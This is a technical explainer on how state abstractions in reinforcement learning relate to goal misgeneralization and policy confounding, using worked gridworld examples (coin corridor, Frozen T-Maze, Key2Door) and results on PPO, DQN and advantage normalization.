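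They also state that a policy is optimal in the ground process exactly when its image is optimal in the abstract one. An optimal ground policy does have an optimal image, but the converse needs an assumption that their proof leaves out, that every ground state has positive weight in some row of $P_\nu$. In the corridor, suppose the coin is always on the right, and give $P_\nu$ one row for each of the four end states and one for the starting distribution, concentrated on (middle, coin right). These rows meet the condition for every policy, but none gives any weight to (middle, coin left). A policy that always steps right therefore gets the highest possible value in every abstract state, even though it earns nothing from (middle, coin left).

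## When does an abstraction fail to carry an objective to new situations?

Each of Li, Walsh and Littman's five conditions compares the states that an abstraction merges. Whether those states meet a condition depends on the reward function, the transition probabilities and which states are compared. A change in any of these can make it unsafe to merge two states that were safe to merge before. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function is correct and does not change, but the agent encounters states that did not occur in training.

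No paper seems to have applied the five classes directly to goal misgeneralization, so connecting them requires combining published theorems about abstraction with steps that follow from the definitions alone.

### Checked on some states, used on others

Let $S_0$ be the set of states an agent has visited in training, and suppose no action leads out of it. The task restricted to $S_0$ is then its own MDP. If, within $S_0$, $\phi$ meets any condition except $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the planning theorem from the 2006 paper applies to this smaller MDP, so solving the abstract version gives a policy that is optimal from every state in $S_0$. The theorem gives no guarantee for states outside $S_0$.

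In the corridor with the coin always on the right, $S_0$ contains three states, one for each position of the agent. The abstraction that drops the coin's position merges none of these visited states, so by definition it satisfies every condition on $S_0$, even model-irrelevance. Over all six states, however, it merges (middle, coin right) with (middle, coin left), and so by definition fails even $\pi^*$-irrelevance.

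At (middle, coin left), the agent steps right because it is in the abstract state "middle", and the only member of that state it visited in training was (middle, coin right), where stepping right was correct. Training could not have discouraged it from stepping right when the coin is on the left. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a situation like (middle, coin right) "non-distinguishing" because every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal.

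Guarantees for learned abstractions assume the same restriction. Abel bounds the loss from using an abstraction that a neural network learns from sampled states, but makes the "friendly assumption" that future states come from the same distribution. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to compress an agent's history into a latent state that predicts rewards and the next latent state. They prove that a perfectly trained encoder groups histories by bisimulation if exact prediction is possible and the training data cover all histories and actions.

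Their training objective also penalizes the encoder less for dropping a variable whose effects are rarer, because the penalty is the lost predictive information averaged over the training data. In the corridor, with actions chosen at random, dropping the coin loses 1 bit of information about the reward if the coin is on each side half the time. The loss falls to 0.08 bits if the coin is on the left 1 per cent of the time, and to zero if it is never on the left.

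How a learned abstraction treats an unfamiliar state depends on how the network generalizes. In *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022) give the example of two points that belong in the same abstract state. The data include one action at the first point and a different action at the second. To group the points together, the algorithm has to predict what each action would have done at the other point. It groups them correctly only if the network's predictions are uniform across the whole region, which cannot be established by checking the observed data.

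The set of visited states also depends on the agent's policy. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) weight the errors of an abstraction by how often a given policy visits each state. They describe an endless chain of cells with a reward at the left end. An abstraction that merges the entire chain into one state counts as valid under a policy that always moves right, because the agent never sees a reward, but not under a policy that always moves left.

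### How much the corridor agent loses

"Always go right" has a regret of 0 when the coin is on the right and 1 when it is on the left. If the coin is on the left a fraction $\alpha$ of the time in training and $\beta$ in deployment, the policy's expected loss is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment. More generally, if $\ell(s)$ is a policy's regret from starting state $s$, then

$$L_{\text{test}}=\sum_s \rho_{\text{test}}(s)\,\ell(s)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{\rho_{\text{test}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{train}}(s)}\;L_{\text{train}}.$$

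When the coin is on the left more often in deployment than in training, the largest ratio in the corridor is $\beta/\alpha$ and the bound is exact. For example, with a ratio of 500, a training loss of 0.001 can become a deployment loss of 0.5. At $\alpha=0$ the ratio is infinite, so even a perfect training record places no limit on the deployment loss.

The last column of this table gives the lowest loss that any policy could achieve in deployment without using the coin's place.

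| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Training loss of "always go right" | Deployment loss of "always go right" | Lowest deployment loss without the coin's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

The abstraction causes the loss when $\beta=0.5$, since no policy that ignores the coin can do better. When $\beta=1$, "always go left" would collect every coin, so the abstraction is harmless. The agent collects none because it still follows the policy that suited the old mix of coin placements.

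Mustakim and Lehnert prove a theorem that separates these two sources of loss. In their setting, training and test tasks have the same rewards and transitions but may start in different states, even in entirely disjoint sets of states. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the test task, $\pi^\phi$ the policy that is optimal in the abstract training MDP, and $J$ the expected return in the test task. Then

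$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^\phi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big[\|\varepsilon_r^{\phi}\|_d+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon_p^{\phi}\|_d+\|\varepsilon_r^{\text{OOD}}\|_d+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon_p^{\text{OOD}}\|_d\Big].$$

The terms marked $\phi$ measure how much the rewards and transitions of individual states differ from those of the abstract state that contains them. The terms marked OOD, for "out of distribution", measure how much the abstract rewards and transitions change between training and test. Each $d$ weights the errors by how often a policy visits each state in the test task, and the sum runs over $\pi^*$ and $\pi^\phi$.

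The transition terms are zero in the corridor, because a step to the right reaches the right end wherever the coin is. For each of the two policies, the reward terms are $2\beta(1-\beta)$ for the abstraction and $|\beta-\alpha|$ for the shift. With $\alpha=0.01$, they are 0.5 and 0.49 at $\beta=0.5$, and 0 and 0.99 at $\beta=1$. The theorem therefore correctly attributes the whole loss to the shift in the second case. But it guarantees nothing here, because the bound summed over both policies is 1.98 at both values of $\beta$, and the total reward available in the corridor is only 1.

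Mustakim and Lehnert also list a source of error that arises when the test task takes the agent into abstract states it seldom or never visited in training. This doesn't happen in the corridor, where the agent passes through the same abstract states as before. If the agent counted its visits to each abstract state to detect unfamiliar situations, it would find nothing unusual until the reward failed to arrive.

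### When the reward or the dynamics change

Changing the reward is the easiest way to break the guarantee. In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) use a 3-by-3 grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the rightmost column. Moving right is best everywhere, so a single abstract state is enough to represent the optimal policy. If the goal moves to the middle column, an agent in the left column should step right and one in the right column should step left, and a single state cannot represent that policy. An abstraction that keeps the column and drops the row still works, but it would be useless for a goal in the top row.

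Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied which abstractions survive such changes. They call an abstraction reward-predictive if the abstract state is enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t]=g_t(\phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t)\quad\text{for all } s,\ t \text{ and } a_1,\dots,a_t.$$

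Hlynsson and Wiskott call the alternative value-predictive. It keeps only what is needed to predict the value of actions under one particular policy. When that policy is optimal, they call the representation reward-maximizing. The single-state abstraction of the grid is an extreme example.

Reward-predictive abstractions are close to model-irrelevance but slightly more permissive, because they only have to predict expected rewards correctly. Suppose one state leads to a reward of 0.5 at every later step, and another leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 at every later step or to no reward at all. Both states have the same expected rewards, so a reward-predictive abstraction may merge them, whereas a model-irrelevance abstraction separates them because their successors differ.

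In one experiment, Lehnert and Littman compressed a 100-cell grid into 50 abstract states in two ways, then reused each abstraction in a second grid with different rewards and transitions. The value-predictive abstraction merged different corners of the first grid, which had similar optimal values. Those corners required different actions in the second grid, and the agent failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. The reward-predictive abstraction merged neighbouring cells, so it preserved the agent's rough location, which was as useful in the second grid as in the first.

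Their combination-lock experiment shows where this advantage ends. The lock has three dials, each numbered 0 to 4, giving 125 states. Each of three actions turns one dial one step. In the training lock, the right dial is broken and spins at random, and the agent earns a reward when the left and middle dials both show 4. The right dial affects neither the reward nor the other dials, so an abstraction that drops it, leaving 25 states, satisfies model-irrelevance.

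Lehnert and Littman then tested the abstractions on two other locks, where a Q-learning agent had to learn a new policy over the old abstract states. Both locks had a new winning combination and a left dial that turned the other way.

| Lock | Broken dial | Winning combination | Learning with the reward-predictive abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Right | Left 4, middle 4 | (source of the abstraction) |
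| Test 1 | Right | Left 2, middle 3 | Much faster than with all 125 states |
| Test 2 | Middle | Left 2, right 3 | Slower than with all 125 states |

In the first test lock, the rewards and dynamics had both changed, but the right dial was still irrelevant, so the merged states were still equivalent. The abstraction worked almost as well as one that Lehnert and Littman wrote by hand. In the second test lock, the agent needed to know the right dial's position, but the abstraction hid it. Reusing the abstraction was therefore worse than learning from scratch, which is called negative transfer. An abstraction based on optimal Q-values showed negative transfer in both test locks.

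A change in rewards or dynamics is therefore harmless as long as it preserves the equivalences between merged states. That depends on the new task, and the agent could not have learned from the training lock which dial would break next.

### Wrong rewards and wrong transitions

Model-irrelevance requires states grouped into the same abstract state to have equal rewards and equal chances of reaching each abstract state. Either condition can fail without the other, which may explain the difference between goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization. If only the reward condition fails, we would expect the agent to pursue the wrong goal competently, whereas if the transition condition fails, we would expect it to become incompetent.

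The first part of this can be proved under some assumptions. Suppose that the transition half holds over all states, including new ones, while the reward half holds only over the visited set $S_0$. Suppose also that each abstract state has at least one visited member. From its experience the agent learns abstract rewards $\bar r$ that match the true reward $R$ throughout $S_0$. Now define another reward function over all ground states,

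$$R'(s,a)=\bar r(\phi(s),a).$$

Merged states have equal rewards under $R'$ by construction and equal transitions by assumption, so $\phi$ satisfies model-irrelevance for $R'$ everywhere. By the planning theorem, the agent's policy is then optimal for $R'$ in every state. The two reward functions agree within $S_0$, so the policy is also optimal for $R$ there. If it is suboptimal for $R$ in the new states, the agent meets the definition of goal misgeneralization in *CoinRun*, because it maximizes $R'$ in both training and the test but $R$ only in training. In the corridor, $R'$ is the reward for reaching the right end. The planning theorem is published, and the rest follows from the definitions.

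The argument explains the agent's competence as well as its wrong goal. Because the abstraction still preserves transitions, the agent correctly predicts which abstract state each action will lead to, even in ground states it has never seen. Suppose instead that a walking robot's abstraction leaves out whether the floor is icy, because the floor never was in training. The same push then carries the robot further on ice than on other floors, so the robot will overshoot and stumble wherever it is heading.

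Published bounds also separate the two kinds of error. Lehnert and Littman consider a linear model over latent states whose one-step predictions are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for transitions. The error in the reward it predicts for step $T$ is then at most

$$\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_p\,W\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}M^t,$$

where $W$ and $M$ measure the size of the model's reward vectors and transition matrices. Take $W=M=1$, which is roughly what their training method produced, and let both one-step errors be 0.01. The bound is 0.01 at the first step and 1 at the hundredth, and transition errors account for 0.99 of that. Errors about transitions can build up over a long plan in a way that errors about rewards do not. But a bound of this kind limits only the size of the errors, and it takes the argument about $R'$ to show that the resulting behaviour will look purposeful.

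Other researchers have made much the same distinction. Ngo and colleagues describe a planning agent with separate models for transitions and rewards, and Freed and colleagues' training objective has one term for "reward sufficiency" and another for "dynamics sufficiency". Neither paper relates the distinction to the five classes of abstraction.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues fits the reading well. Each state consists of the agent's position and the goal's position. One policy reliably goes to where the goal was in training, even after the goal has moved, so it has in effect merged states that differ only in the goal's position. Movement works the same way in all of these states, but the reward is in a different place in each. Their test correctly classified both this policy and one that always found the goal as goal-directed agents. It classified a policy that had lost its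 competence as a non-agent.

### Where the distinction blurs

Many tasks end when the agent reaches the goal, and the end of an episode is a transition. Suppose that only the coin ends the episode in the corridor, so an agent that steps onto an empty end can keep acting from there. A step to the right from (middle, coin right) then ends the episode, while the same step from (middle, coin left) does not. Both halves of model-irrelevance fail. Yet the agent's first step is the same as before, and in a longer corridor it would walk to the right end just as competently. Only on arrival would it be in a situation it never met in training, where it might do anything.

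Hlynsson and Wiskott's grid has this feature too. Reaching the goal column ends the episode, so moving the goal changes the transitions as well as the rewards. It is reasonable to count the end of an episode as part of the reward half, since it marks the goal in these tasks. But then the proof about $R'$ no longer applies as it stands, because the agent may have no good plan for an episode that continues unexpectedly.

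The reward function can also depend on the transitions. $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, so if the agent earns its reward by arriving somewhere, $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ depends on where the action leads. A fault in the transitions then appears in the rewards as well. Attaching the reward to the agent's current state keeps the two separate.

Even then, a failure of the transition half can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. For example, suppose an agent in a long corridor earns 1 for each step it spends at the right end, and a switch on the wall reverses its controls. The switch was off throughout training, so the agent's abstraction leaves it out. When the switch is on, each cell still gives the same reward, and only the transition half fails. The agent chooses "right" in every cell, walks to the left end and stays there, so an observer would conclude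 that it wanted to reach the left end.

An agent that always chooses "right" maximizes a reward for doing so in both training and the test, so its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization under the definition in *CoinRun* if $R'$ can be any reward function. But every policy maximizes some reward of this sort, including the policy of a robot that keeps falling over, so the definition needs a restriction on $R'$. Langosco and colleagues' priors over reward functions provide one. *Goal Misgeneralization* provides another by requiring a non-trivial task on which the model still scores near the optimum.

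The second test lock also makes the distinction less clear. Its merged states differ only in the position of the right dial, which doesn't affect how the left and middle dials move. Apart from the end of the episode, the abstraction therefore fails only to predict rewards. Yet the agent learned slowly rather than competently pursuing a wrong combination. Lehnert and Littman had transferred only the abstraction, so the agent had to learn new values from rewards that depended on a dial it couldn't see. An agent pursues the wrong goal competently only if it keeps its old rewards or policy as well as the abstraction.

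That lock could still be solved under the abstraction. Episodes began with the left dial on 2 and the right dial on 4, so an agent that kept turning the right dial would have reached the winning 3 in four turns without seeing it. As with $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the abstract states could represent a good policy, but the agent was slow to learn it.

These cases weaken the reading only where it implies that a broken transition half always produces incompetent behaviour. The effects of a broken half depend on how systematic the errors are and when they arise. An intact transition half, together with rewards carried over from training, is still enough to produce competent behaviour in new situations.

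### Coverage at the expense of value

A coarse abstraction gives the agent instructions for situations it has never met, which is both its main benefit and the source of the problem. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026), which presents work from 2018 to 2021, formalizes this trade-off for a source task and a target task whose states are mapped to a shared set of abstract states. The transfer cover is the set of ground states in the target task whose abstract state also occurs in the source task. In those states the agent can reuse what it has learned.

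Transfer value measures how good the reused behaviour can be. One abstraction has greater transfer value than another if it permits a policy that is at least as good, in every state, as every policy the other permits. Vereecken and colleagues prove that if one abstraction has strictly greater transfer value than another, the worse abstraction merges two states it covers, while the better one either separates them or leaves at least one of them uncovered. The better abstraction also permits a policy that treats those two states differently.

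Suppose the coin is always on the right of the corridor in the source task but can be on either side in the target task. An abstraction that leaves out the coin's position covers all the target states, but every policy over it goes the wrong way in one of the two middle states. An abstraction that includes the coin's position covers only the states with the coin on the right. The agent inherits no instruction at (middle, coin left) and has to learn what to do there, but it can learn the correct action. Goal misgeneralization therefore requires coverage, because the agent must have inherited an instruction to follow.

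Vereecken and colleagues conclude that an abstraction cannot have both maximal cover and maximal value "in all but the most trivial cases". Their framework keeps the actions the same in both tasks. The homomorphism that instead translates "left" and "right" into "towards the coin" and "away from the coin" achieves both in the corridor, but it requires the coin's location.

A coarse abstraction can carry an objective over to infinitely many new states, as in Mustakim and Lehnert's version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent searches for a goal on an endless grid. It never observes its position, and after each move it learns only whether it got closer to the goal or further away. Training episodes start within three steps of the goal, and test episodes start further out. An agent that remembers its last few moves and the responses to them can work out which way to go from any distance.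 In their experiment, remembering one or two steps led to many more mistakes than remembering four. This short history works as an abstraction because it keeps information about the goal's direction, which affects the best move, and drops the distance, which doesn't.

Mustakim and Lehnert also derive a result from their theorem that favours small abstractions. With a fixed amount of training, having more abstract states reduces the errors from merging but makes the agent more likely to face abstract states at test time that it rarely saw in training. The total error is therefore lowest at an intermediate number of abstract states. This result assumes that the frequencies of abstract states in training and test are random draws from a uniform distribution. The bound also contains a separate term for differences between the abstract training and test tasks, and the result does not show that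 having fewer abstract states shrinks this term. In the corridor with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, that term accounts for the entire loss. Reducing the number of abstract states helps only if the merged states do not differ in anything the objective depends on.

Comparing many tasks can show what the objective depends on. Walsh and colleagues proposed an algorithm that samples source tasks from a distribution, solves each one and finds the variables that matter in it. The algorithm keeps any variable that mattered in at least one task, drops the rest and then plans or learns afresh in the target task. They state that with enough source tasks the guarantees for planning carry over to the target task for every class except $\pi^*$-irrelevance, but they omit the proof. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* also develops abstractions with guarantees relative to a distribution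 of tasks, and describes pathological cases where abstraction makes performance worse.

Walsh and colleagues' algorithm avoids one of the corridor's two failures because it transfers only the abstraction. If the coin is always on the right in the source tasks and always on the left in the target, the agent can ignore the coin's position and learn "always go left" without loss. If the coin's position varies within the target task, the agent needs a source task where it varied too. When a variable matters in a fraction $p$ of tasks, a sample of $m$ independent tasks includes none of those with probability $(1-p)^m$, which is 37 per cent for $p=0.01$ and $m=100$. Reducing this to 5 per cent takes about 300 tasks. Walsh and colleagues warn that the selected variables may be insufficient when the sample is small or the target task is rare.

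A designer who knows the target task can compare it with the training task directly. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends a bisimulation-based distance to states from two different MDPs and derives explicit bounds for transferring a policy from one to the other. Calculating the distance requires the rewards and transitions of both MDPs, so a designer cannot use it to protect an agent from situations they did not foresee.

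## Why does training lead agents to ignore what their objective depends on?

An agent that never meets a coin on the left has no reason to attend to the coin. But agents can also lose a distinction they have met many times and once used correctly. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) traces this to the agent's own policy. As an agent settles on one way of doing a task, it keeps visiting the same states, and within those states it may be able to predict a variable that matters from one that doesn't. The paper calls this policy confounding.

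### The Frozen T-Maze

In the main example, an agent starts at the left of a maze and has to reach either a green or a purple goal at the far end. A green or purple signal at the starting cell indicates which goal is correct. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. After the first cell it observes only its location, but it can remember what it saw earlier.

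An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal, because arriving at the green goal could mean a reward of 1 or −1. Now suppose the agent has learned to go up first on green and down first on purple, and then to take the shortest path. From the first step on, it is on the upper path only if the signal was green, so it can infer the signal from its location and no longer needs to remember it. This works only if the two routes share no cells. The maze has other shortest routes, and some of them would still require the agent to remember the signal.

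Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and tested them in a version with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slide from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that saw green and slid down should still head for the green goal, but one that relies on its location will behave as if it had seen purple. Average returns were much lower in the icy maze. The ice forces the agent off its usual route, but the agent could have taken the same detours in the original maze. Suau and colleagues use the term "out-of-trajectory generalization" for the ability to cope with such detours.

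### What a policy makes unnecessary

The theory describes each state by a set of variables, such as the agent's location and the signal it saw. A state representation is an abstraction $\phi$ that keeps some of these variables, possibly different ones in different states. The representation is *Markov* if it satisfies model-irrelevance, meaning that the states it merges have matching rewards and transitions. A Markov representation is *minimal* if dropping any other variable would break this condition. In the T-Maze, the minimal representation is the initial signal and the current location.

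A *π-Markov* representation has to meet the condition only where the policy $\pi$ goes. Let $\mathcal{S}^\pi$ be the set of states that the agent visits under $\pi$. Then for every $s$ in $\mathcal{S}^\pi$ and every action $a$ that $\pi$ sometimes takes there,

$$\mathcal{R}(s,a)=\mathcal{R}^\pi(\phi(s),a), \qquad \sum_{s'\in\bar{s}'\cap\,\mathcal{S}^\pi}\mathcal{T}(s,a,s')=\Pr\nolimits^\pi(\bar{s}'\mid\phi(s),a),$$

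where $\mathcal{R}^\pi$ and $\Pr^\pi$ are the rewards and probabilities that the agent observes while following $\pi$. A π-minimal representation is one from which no further variable can go. Under the best policy in the T-Maze, location alone is π-minimal from the first step on. A policy of never moving needs no variables at all.

Proposition 1 in the paper compares the two kinds of representation. Let $F^*$ be the variables in any minimal representation. For every policy there is a π-Markov representation whose variables satisfy

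$$F^\pi \subseteq F^* \quad \text{in every visited state},$$

and for some policies the inclusion is strict. The first part holds because a representation that is valid in all states is also valid in the visited ones. For the second part, suppose a policy never takes a certain action. States that the agent can reach only through that action drop out of $\mathcal{S}^\pi$, and a variable that mattered only because of those states becomes unnecessary.

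This may look like a harmless saving. To show what is wrong with it, Suau and colleagues borrow the do-operator from causal inference, which stands for setting a variable to a value by intervention instead of waiting to observe it. They call a representation confounded by $\pi$ if, for some states and some action,

$$\mathcal{R}^\pi(\phi(s),a)\neq\mathcal{R}^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\phi(s)),a) \quad\text{or}\quad \Pr\nolimits^\pi(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),a)\neq\Pr\nolimits^\pi(\phi(s')\mid\mathrm{do}(\phi(s)),a).$$

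The left side of each inequality covers only the merged states that the agent visits, while the do-operator covers all of them. An agent that follows the best policy to the green goal always receives a reward of 1. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the reward is 1 or −1, depending on a signal that can no longer be inferred from its location.

Theorem 1 states that if a π-Markov representation uses strictly fewer variables than a minimal Markov representation in some state, it is confounded by $\pi$. The proof is by contradiction. If the representation were not confounded, its rewards and transition probabilities would hold for every merged state, visited or not. It would then be Markov with fewer variables than the minimal representation, which contradicts the fact that no variable can be removed from the latter.

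A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If an agent always starts in the same cell and repeats the same moves, the clock predicts its position. The agent can then choose every action by the time and ignore where it is, even though no minimal representation contains the clock. Suau and colleagues connect this with earlier experiments in which game-playing agents relied on the on-screen timer or background clouds.

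The theorem shows only that an agent *can* do without the signal. Keeping it would not reduce the reward, so experiments are needed to determine whether a neural network drops it.

### Training and testing in three gridworlds

In Key2Door, one of two further tasks that accompany the T-Maze, the agent must collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It doesn't observe whether it has the key, so it must remember having been to the key's cell. Since every training episode starts near the key, an agent that goes straight to the key and then to the door always has the key by the time it is far along the corridor.

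Diversion shows that the problem does not depend on memory. Here the agent observes its full state as eight binary digits, seven for its column and one for its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the row digit never changes and the agent can stop using it.

| Task | What the agent needs to know | What suffices under the best policy | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal and its location | Its location | Ice moves it to the other path |
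| Key2Door | Whether it has the key, and its location | Its location | It starts beside the door without the key |
| Diversion | Its row and column | Its column | A diversion sign forces it into the bottom row |

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is *on-policy*, meaning it updates a policy using only experience that the current policy has just produced. Deep Q-network (DQN), a neural version of Q-learning, is *off-policy*. It learns from samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer, including experience from earlier policies.

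In all three tasks, PPO's return in the test version first rose along with its return in training. Then, as the agent committed to one route, the test return fell while the training return stayed high. DQN performed optimally in both versions long after it had converged.

Low returns alone don't prove that the agents had stopped using the signal. To test this, the experimenters switched the signal from green to purple in a PPO agent's memory of the T-Maze and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right cell, where the agent has to choose a goal, so the agent had learned to use the signal for that choice. By 100,000 steps, further training had removed this effect, and the signal influenced only the agent's first move.

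### Why on-policy training is more exposed

A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so thousands of updates on one route can change what it does elsewhere. A table that stores a separate value for each state would not forget in this way, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. The risk of forgetting is greatest when the training data cover few routes. This happens as an on-policy method converges, because its data come from its own policy, which departs from its usual routes less often as it improves and becomes more consistent.

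DQN's advantage should therefore shrink when it keeps less old experience, and it did. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, DQN coped with the ice, but with 10,000 its test return declined. The buffer discards its oldest experiences first, and in the original set-up the agent's rate of random exploration fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 therefore contains none of that exploration by step 30,000, while the larger one keeps the agent's first random moves until step 100,000. The other two tasks gave similar results.

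Continued randomness can make up for a small buffer. In the T-Maze, DQN with a buffer of 10,000 experiences did well again when it kept choosing a random action one time in ten. PPO's test return no longer fell after it had converged when the environment replaced 20 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones. Both changes also worked in Diversion, where a single stray move can put the agent in the other row. They did not help in Key2Door, where an agent has to move almost the whole length of the corridor the wrong way to reach the door without the key. Occasional random actions hardly ever produce such an episode.

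Forgetting is not the only cost of merging states that look alike under the current policy, since the merger can also stop the policy from improving. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, show this with a maze in which chance sends the agent to an upper corridor with probability $1-\epsilon$ and to a lower one with probability $\epsilon$. At the last cell of either corridor, stepping right earns 1. Stepping up earns $5/\gamma^5$ in the upper corridor but costs $5(2-\epsilon)/(\epsilon\gamma^5)$ in the lower one. If the agent merges the two last cells, the average reward for stepping up is

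$$(1-\epsilon)\frac{5}{\gamma^5}-\epsilon\,\frac{5(2-\epsilon)}{\epsilon\,\gamma^5}=-\frac{5}{\gamma^5}.$$

Stepping right is then the sensible choice. As long as the agent always steps right, the two cells have the same value, so it has little reason from experience to distinguish them. PPO agents learning from pixels got stuck this way, with a return of about 4.8. An algorithm that also trained the representation to predict rewards and transitions distinguished the cells and reached a return of about 8.

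### Weighting experience by its advantage

PPO is a policy gradient method, a type of method that makes an action more likely in proportion to how well it turned out. The simplest version weights each action by its Q-value. Most versions in use first subtract the state's average value and weight by the difference, called the advantage, because this makes the updates less noisy. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argues that the subtraction also weakens policy confounding.

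Suppose the agent's value estimate sees only the representation $\phi(s)$, while the Q-value comes from the rewards that actually followed in the full state. The advantage is then

$$A^\pi_\phi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(\phi(s)).$$

The value $V^\pi(\phi(s))$ is an average of Q-values over all pairs of a merged state and an action, weighted by how often each pair occurs. Let $p$ be the share of the pair $(s,a)$ itself, and $\tilde{Q}$ the average over the other pairs. Then $V^\pi(\phi(s))=p\,Q^\pi(s,a)+(1-p)\,\tilde{Q}$, and so

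$$A^\pi_\phi(s,a)=(1-p)\left(Q^\pi(s,a)-\tilde{Q}\right).$$

The more common a state-action pair is, the smaller its weight in each update. Suau analyzes this in a version of Key2Door where the agent observes whether it has the key but represents only its location. At location 6, next to the door, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. These Q-values are the same under any policy, but the advantages change as the policy improves.

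| Chance that the policy takes the best action | Share of visits to location 6 without the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as weights, every routine trip to the door reinforces "move right at location 6" at full strength, while the rare visits without the key have a weight of 0 and do nothing to counter it. With advantages, the weight on the routine trips falls to 0.006 and the weight on a rare mistake is nearly 1. The table also bears on why noise failed in Key2Door. With only two actions, replacing one action in five with a random one still leaves the agent taking the best action 90 per cent of the time, and at that rate it practically never reaches the door without the key.

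Subtracting the average doesn't change the exact gradient, so the benefit must come from training on finite batches of experience. A batch may well contain no visit without the key. Training on advantages then teaches the agent nothing about the key, but it also does little to erase what the agent learned earlier, when it still wandered. The method can only preserve a distinction the agent has already learned, so it wouldn't help in the corridor where the coin is always on the right, because the agent has learned none there.

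Suau tested the idea in the same three gridworlds, again over 10 seeds, with PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while agents trained on Q-values did well only in training. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

These results seem to contradict the earlier ones, because the PPO agents in *Bad Habits* also trained on advantages and still failed. Suau attributes their failure to the way most PPO programs *normalize* the advantages in each batch, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In a batch that consists only of visits to location 6 with the key, under the policy in the last row of the table, the advantage is 0.006 nine times in ten and −0.044 the rest of the time, when the agent moves left. The mean is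 0.001 and the standard deviation 0.015, so normalization turns the 0.006 into 0.33 and restores the pressure that had faded. In Key2Door, PPO with normalized advantages did fail the test that PPO with raw advantages passed. But normalization leaves the relative weights within a batch mostly unchanged, so the damage more likely comes from keeping the updates large after there is nothing left to learn.

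Research on language models gives this diagnosis some indirect support. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, also object that normalization keeps updates from shrinking as a policy nears the optimum. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems with and without normalization. Without it, the model reached a similar training reward and scored better on competition problems outside the training set. But *Magistral* (2025) compared three ways of handling advantages, including no normalization, and found no significant difference in evaluation performance. Neither experiment tested for policy confounding.

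The gridworld tests do not fully establish the mechanism either. In the T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values eventually took a single route for each signal, whereas those trained on advantages kept using several. The advantage-trained agents therefore had more varied training data, which alone might have preserved the signal. The theorem also assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from observed returns. If a network estimates them from the same reduced representation, the formula no longer holds in this form. Suau does not claim that the resulting representations are guaranteed to be causal and draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

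*Learning Endogenous Representation in Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Estimation* gives another reason to expect advantages to suit causal representations. It shows that the advantage function can be written using only variables causally related to the agent's actions, which is not generally possible for value functions. This helps an agent leave out distractions, but in the T-Maze the agent leaves out too much.

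### Evidence from larger tasks

The gridworlds are teaching examples designed to show the effect clearly, but it also appears in harder tasks. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control simulated walking robots, then started each agent from the middle of another successful agent's run. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, PPO agents failed 3.9 per cent of the time from states in their own runs and 81.6 per cent from states in other PPO agents' runs. Each agent kept its balance by holding a particular posture and often fell when it had to start from another agent's. On a four-legged robot, which is harder to topple, PPO's failure rate rose only from 1.0 to 3.5 per cent.

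Suau and colleagues read this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which agents memorize what to do in familiar postures. The evidence fits that reading, but the agents may instead never have learned to handle other postures. Off-policy training didn't prevent the failures here either. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that also encourages varied actions, failed in 38.0 per cent of relays with one another on Humanoid, and those trained with TD3, another off-policy method, failed in 60.5 per cent.

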